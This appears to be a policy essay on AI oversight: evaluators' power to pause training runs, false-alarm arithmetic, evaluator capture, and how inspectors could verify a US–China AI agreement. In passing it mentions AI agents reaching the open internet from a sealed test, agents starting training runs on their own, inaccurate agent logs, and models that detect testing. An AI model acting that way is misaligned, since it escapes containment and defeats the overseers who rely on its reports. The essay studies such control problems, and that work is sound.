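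Suppose an evaluator had noticed the message board after one day, and the board of directors had needed five days to meet and decide. The decision would have come three days after the attack began. If the evaluator had been allowed to impose a temporary hold, it could have stopped the agents on the first day, and the directors could have decided afterwards. Because a hold allows action before the decision, it is the most useful of the five options when time is short.

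An automatic halt would be faster still, but someone has to write the rule in advance. A rule such as "stop if agents reach the open internet from a sealed test" is fairly easy to check, but "stop if the model is deceptive" is harder because evaluators can disagree about what counts as deception. The rule should also trigger the halt without anyone having to request it. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was automatic only once a government complained, and governments waited years to do so.

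### How often would the alarm be right?

When breaches are rare, a single alarm is weak grounds for a long halt, even if the test seems accurate. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2 of 1,000 training runs involve a real breach, and evaluators detect 90% of breaches but wrongly raise an alarm on 2% of sound runs. On average, they would raise about 1.8 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms would be justified.

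Suppose a second, independent team checks every alarm, confirming 90% of real breaches and wrongly confirming 5% of false alarms. That leaves about 1.6 correct alarms and 1.0 false alarms, so about 62% of the confirmed alarms are correct. Because the second team also dismisses a tenth of the real breaches that the first team caught, a run it clears is still nearly five times as likely as an average run to involve a breach, so someone should keep watching it.

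Whether to act depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the share of alarms that are justified, H the harm that a justified halt prevents, and C the cost of halting a sound run. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile on average if

q·H > (1 − q)·C

Stopping a run after the first alarm makes sense only if H is more than about 11 times C. After confirmation, H only has to be more than about 0.6 times C. Suppose C is 100 for needlessly abandoning a run and 3 for needlessly holding it for three days. Abandoning it on the first alarm then makes sense only if H is above about 1,100, while holding it makes sense if H is above about 33, as long as three days is enough to prevent the harm. The same weak evidence can therefore justify a short hold but not a long halt.

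The second team has to be independent, because if both teams rely on the same misleading logs, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. If it wrongly confirms half of the false alarms instead of 5%, only about 14% of the confirmed alarms are justified. In June, the public effort to check the Amazon report came mostly after the government had halted the models.

### Should evaluators be able to stop a run themselves?

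The best reason to give evaluators the power to halt work is that they would not have to wait for the people they report to, who may not want to act. A company that stops a training run bears the losses from the delay itself, while much of the harm it avoids would have fallen on others. Competition makes this worse, because even a worried chief executive may hesitate to stop if rivals continue, and officials may hesitate to hold back a national champion.

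To limit the damage from errors like the one in the false-alarm example, an evaluator's hold could expire after a few days unless an independent team confirmed the finding, and only a regulator or court could extend it. The temporary orders for banks already work somewhat like this, except that the agency issues them. The notice, evidence and appeal that the senators requested would suit the longer halt, but requiring all of them before a three-day hold would defeat its purpose.

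Capture is a harder problem. A company has reason to influence an evaluator who can stop a run worth a great deal of money, and many qualified evaluators might later want to work for the company. Nuclear and bank regulators rotate inspectors and impose cooling-off periods, during which inspectors may not join a company they inspected. Charnock and colleagues recommend considering both measures for AI, but admit that rotation needs more evaluators than may be available and that cooling-off periods make hiring harder.

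Politicians can also capture a power to halt. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary, whose department had already blacklisted Anthropic, celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but a government with no published standard cannot easily rule that out. Published criteria that apply to every developer would help more than moving the decision from one official to another.

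A company might also blame an accident on the evaluator who did not stop it. Companies already cite outside testing in their own defence. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. That was relevant evidence, but if those testers had had the power to halt work, not using it would have looked like approval. The law could make clear that the company stays responsible whether or not anyone imposes a hold, but the public might still blame the evaluator.

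The most serious objection is that evaluators with more power might learn less. Charnock and colleagues already expect that some employees will censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. An engineer who knows that an offhand worry could stop a colleague's project has more reason to keep quiet. Evaluators might also hesitate to raise minor concerns if everyone treated them as the first step towards a halt.

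Direct access to logs and models would make evaluators less dependent on what employees choose to say. It would also help if the evaluator who talks to staff passed evidence to a colleague outside the company, who would decide whether to impose a hold. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners already leave such orders to someone else, though a sensible engineer would still know that the evaluator might pass on what they say.

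Companies can react the same way as their employees. As long as evaluators work by invitation, a company that fears a halt can invite someone less demanding, or nobody. A power to halt would therefore probably need a law that also guarantees access. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and in June he argued that the government should be able to block a model's deployment if third-party assessment shows unacceptable risks. Evaluators would then supply the finding and the government would decide, but blocking deployment would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

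## Could read-only inspection verify a US–China agreement on AI?

An American law could make American companies admit evaluators, but it would not let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China put inspectors inside each other's AI companies. These inspectors could probably verify limits on large training runs at companies that both governments know about. They would have much more trouble detecting small experiments, copied models and secret data centres, and someone else would have to act on what they found.

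### Inside the other country's companies

Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, call their idea whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors could walk around each other's AI companies and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. This is party-on-party inspection, with far more access than the Americans had at Votkinsk.

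The main attraction of read-only inspection is that it needs no new technology. AI companies already log their experiments, and according to Choussat and Khoja, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could have AI agents read these records first and flag anything suspicious.

Suppose the agreement limited automated AI research, in which AI agents design and test better AI with little human help. Inspectors would start with the jobs using the most computing power and check whether each was research into making models more capable. They would also check how long agents had worked without supervision, how much computing power the company was using to run its own models internally, and whether an agent had started a training run by itself. If a huge job was labeled "customer support", an inspector could read its code, compare it with the team's messages and question the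 engineer, so a cheating company would have to keep the code, the messages and the engineer's account consistent.

But small jobs can also be important. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the improvements with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power. Experiments that small would be far down an inspector's list. Still, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a bigger test, which would give inspectors another chance to notice the research.

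A limit on post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, would be harder to check. Inspectors would test the model before and after post-training, and examine the training data to see which abilities it was meant to improve. Choussat and Khoja would still allow safety training and work in narrow fields such as medicine. They think the before-and-after tests would give inspectors clear criteria, which seems optimistic. Scher points out that nobody can yet reliably put an upper limit on what a model can do, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Training on formally verified code, which Choussat and Khoja would allow, could also make a model better at programming in general, including the programming needed for AI research.

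The logs may also be wrong, as METR found with some of the agents it investigated after the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors who used a company's own agents to read its logs would be relying on AI both to produce accurate logs and to report accurately what they contain.

### Who would do the stopping?

Choussat and Khoja describe access that is read-only, but they also write that inspectors could "enforce" limits on research, "limit" how long agents work alone and "disallow" the deployment of a model. Nobody can do any of that with permission to read. The proposal makes more sense with the two jobs separated:

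| Rule | What inspectors could see | What a company or government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on automated research | The largest jobs, and how long agents work alone | Stop the job, or make the agents wait for approval |
| Limit on post-training | The training data, and test results before and after | Forbid the training or the model's deployment |
| Data centre for running models only | Whether the hardware could still support training | Order the refit |
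| Kill switch | Whether it exists and works in a test | Use it |

Choussat and Khoja write elsewhere that governments would enforce the policies, which is probably what they mean here. This could work well domestically, since American officials with the legal power to do so could stop an American company the day an inspector reported it.

Read-only inspection is much weaker across the border. An American inspector who discovered a banned training run in China would tell Washington, and Washington would complain to Beijing, which might have ordered the run. If Beijing denied everything, the obvious American response would be to restart the same kind of work at home. Iklé would call this a restorative measure, and it would impose no extra penalty on the cheat.

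### Are the secrets already out?

Choussat and Khoja accept that inspectors would learn trade secrets but argue that this would not change much, because employees already move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on Slack. A determined government can also bribe staff or break into the network. Scher agrees that company security would probably not withstand a well-resourced state, and adds that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

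This is a good argument against treating the secrets as safe, but an inspector could learn more than a spy, who may get only part of the code. The inspector could read the whole repository and ask the people who wrote it to explain it. Anthropic evidently thinks it has secrets left, since it removed most of METR's most informative evidence from the November assessment. The American government seems to agree, since in June it would not let foreign nationals even use Fable 5 without a licence. Under whole-lab inspection, it would have to let Chinese officials read the code behind Anthropic's models.

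The country that is ahead also has more to lose from inspection. In May Anthropic warned that Chinese companies could narrow the gap with American models to only a few months, according to CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Inspecting whole labs could give away much of the American lead, and American inspectors would probably learn less in return.

The loss would matter most if the agreement collapsed. While it lasted, neither country could use what it had learned for banned work. But both would have to decide whether to allow inspection before they knew how long the agreement would last. This is the same trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

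An AI reviewer could ease this problem. Scher describes one that would examine a company's code and report only findings relevant to the agreement, such as the presence of a new training algorithm, without showing the inspectors the code. Both governments would have to trust the reviewer and be sure that the company had shown it everything.

### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Inspectors can read only the logs of companies they know about. To look for other companies, Choussat and Khoja would require the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, compare those records with the chips at declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use.

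According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), such methods work better for new chips than for old ones, because the production of new chips depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today.

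Chips already in circulation are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would stay unaccounted for. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips by counting alone, the two governments would have to account for the world's stock to within half a percent.

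Satellites can help detect data centres that are large enough. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on such a small building. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records have the same limit, since a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as an ordinary medium-sized business.

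How much this matters depends on what the agreement bans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A hidden cluster would then need roughly this long to break each limit:

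| Hidden cluster | What it looks like from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | A building with a hospital's air conditioning | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

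A limit of 10²⁷ is fairly easy to verify this way, because breaking it in secret takes either a huge site or many years. The stricter limit would rule out much more of the dangerous work, but a cheat could break it with equipment that satellites would not detect. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a government actively hides its site, nobody can fully rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Both limits will also catch less over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

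Choussat and Khoja are probably right that the two countries could detect a very large secret project, especially one that needed new chips. Their case is weaker for medium-sized projects. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find more of them than technology would. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier AI research, and whole-lab inspectors would notice if fifty of a company's best engineers stopped coming to work. But as AI takes over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who might reveal it.

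Whole-lab inspection could still make a hidden site less useful. A team that makes a discovery on a small secret cluster may want to exploit it on a large one, where inspectors would be watching. Scher suggests checking the training code there for undeclared methods.

### Would threats keep the doors open?

Choussat and Khoja propose deterrence as a fallback if either country refuses inspectors or later expels them. The other country could cut off its rival's supply of chips, sabotage key suppliers, poison the data in its rival's training runs or damage its rival's hardware with a cyberattack.

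Export controls are a real threat, but the United States has already imposed many of them. It tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China again just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The threat of snapback against Iran was weaker for the same reason, because American sanctions were already in place. Washington could restore the threat by relaxing the controls in exchange for inspection, but China could then stockpile chips before breaking the deal. China also has some leverage, as it showed last year when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs.

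Sabotage is a worse idea. Choussat and Khoja list a spiral of retaliatory sabotage among the dangers that a slowdown should prevent. Planning for sabotage would also make every inspector a suspect, because someone who knows a data centre's layout and software could help plan an attack on it. Iraq had good reason to suspect UNSCOM's inspectors of spying, and China would have good reason to suspect inspectors too if Washington had announced that cyberattacks were its backup plan.

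### Counting chips instead of reading messages

Other plans focus on a company's computers more than on the company itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, which governments could do now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) raises more concern about intrusion on the host. It classes site visits as established but invasive, and video inspection as invasive mainly during setup.

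Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are used for. To verify their use, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the owner register every job and that inspectors check a sample by rerunning parts of it. The owner would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned training run.

How demanding this is depends on the limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and on the earlier assumption a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000. If that were the limit, the owner would have to explain more than 90% of each month's use. Even 95% would not be enough for long, because the unexplained 5% would add up to a banned run in two months. Under a limit of 10²⁷, the owner could explain nothing for years before the data centre had had enough chip-hours to break the rule.

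To rerun a job, the two countries would have to agree on whose computer to use, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it or would steal the code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. The record is raw evidence of what the cluster did, which somebody still has to interpret, and the method cannot find undeclared computers.

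A simpler option is to restrict the cables. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. That leaves enough capacity to answer users' questions, but not enough to join thousands of other chips in an efficient training run. The inspectors would need physical access but would not see any code.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of their verification methods needed years of research before they could be used. For an emergency, they proposed granting more access, since an inspector in the building can often do the job of a device that hasn't been invented yet. Whole-lab inspection takes that substitution about as far as it can go. It would be a reasonable temporary measure while engineers built something less intrusive, and Choussat and Khoja describe it partly that way.

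#### Inspections that start by themselves

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose a new international organisation instead of two national teams. It would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a government asked or the data looked odd. A sufficiently strange pattern would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The need to make such an accusation has kept the OPCW's challenge inspections unused.

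This is not an enforcement trigger, because nothing follows automatically from a bad result. It would also need careful tuning to limit false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, it would lead to 100 to 300 needless inspections a month, and the OPCW has about 100 inspectors in total.

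#### A treaty with prohibitions

MIRI's draft treaty goes much further than any of these. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, it would move AI chips into monitored facilities, with monitoring required above 16 H100s, and ban large training runs. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on computing power obsolete. If inspectors could not establish what some chips were being used for, those chips would have to be switched off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

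That last rule is the best idea in these plans. It works like the IAEA's power to report a state when the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place, but with a physical consequence. A company that hid its logs would lose the use of its chips, so it would no longer benefit from obstructing inspection.

The rule still needs a government willing to switch them off. Scher writes that the draft requires each country to "prohibit and prevent" banned research but does not specify the enforcement in detail. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it seems more plausible for private companies than for a secret project run by the government meant to enforce the ban.

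### How much is an AI model like a missile?

Choussat and Khoja close with the Cold War. If inspectors could count warheads in Siberia, they argue, other inspectors can check work logs in Shenzhen. The two jobs differ in several ways:

| | Missiles and nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | The banned items themselves | Chips, but not directly what the chips are used for |
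| Civilian use | None for a missile, a lot for uranium | Nearly all chips and models |
| Speed of change | Slow enough for inspection rules to last decades | New abilities every 6 to 24 months |
| Copying | Another missile needs more parts and labour | Another copy of a model needs only storage |
| Yearly pay | $80,000–130,000 for IAEA and OPCW inspectors | $500,000–3 million for senior engineers |
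| Owners | Mostly governments and their suppliers | Mostly private companies |
| A short lead | A few extra missiles change little | A few months could matter a lot if AI speeds up AI research |

The figures for pay and speed come from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who raise them as limits of the comparison.

Someone defending the analogy can answer most of the points in this table. Civilian use is an old problem, since Votkinsk made a legal missile next to a banned one and the IAEA spends its time checking uranium for power stations. The Soviet inspectors in Utah were watching a private company, Hercules. Paying 200 inspectors $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, which two large governments could easily afford. AI inspectors would also have an advantage that missile inspectors lacked, because every large training run needs scarce chips from a handful of factories and leaves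 detailed records. Only two countries would have to agree, and party-on-party inspection has worked best between two countries.

The problems in the rows on copying and short leads are much harder to address. Blowing up an SS-20 destroyed it for good, but a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have another copy, so there is no equivalent of the elimination report that American and Soviet inspectors signed. A stolen or hidden copy could also keep doing research at a site nobody inspects.

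Cheating is harder to deter if even a short lead in AI is valuable. In the earlier algebra, a 25% chance of punishment was enough to deter a cheat that stood to gain 10 or lose 30. If a few months' lead in AI made the gain 90, the chance would have to be 75%. The railcar dispute at Votkinsk could safely take weeks to settle, but a few weeks of undetected automated research might matter a great deal. That depends on how much AI can speed up its own development, which is still disputed, partly because nobody knows how much a shortage of computing power would slow it.

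The analogy therefore works best for large training runs at known companies, which resemble the declared missile bases of the INF Treaty. It works worst for research, because a ban on AI research looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system and covers work that a few people can do in an ordinary building.

This also limits how much reassurance a clean inspection could give. Suppose whole-lab inspectors would catch 90% of cheating at declared companies, other methods would catch 10% of cheating elsewhere, and cheating was equally likely in either place. Together they would catch half of all cheating, so a clean result would reassure a rival no more than one from the mediocre inspectorate in the earlier example. A sensible cheat would avoid the inspected companies, so the real reassurance would be weaker still.

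### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official steps so far involve talks and alerts. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. In *Bessent*, an Associated Press story, Sedensky (2026) quotes him calling for "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Sedensky also reports that President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI down because he thought slowing down would help China catch up. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

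Later that week Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to create the incident channel and hold a regular dialogue on AI, with a session due in November (Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

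The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reports. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The dispute over chips remained unresolved.

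None of these announcements gives either country the right to inspect anything. An incident channel is useful only if the government that had the incident decides to report it. On Wan and colleagues' scale, this counts as consultation, two levels below verified compliance.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend starting with a modest exchange of technical practices and advise against an arms-control-style deal for now. A larger agreement would also face a practical obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* points out that neither government has an institution that combines skill in testing models with authority over national security. Before either country could send inspectors to the other's AI companies, it would have to decide which of its officials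 they would report to.
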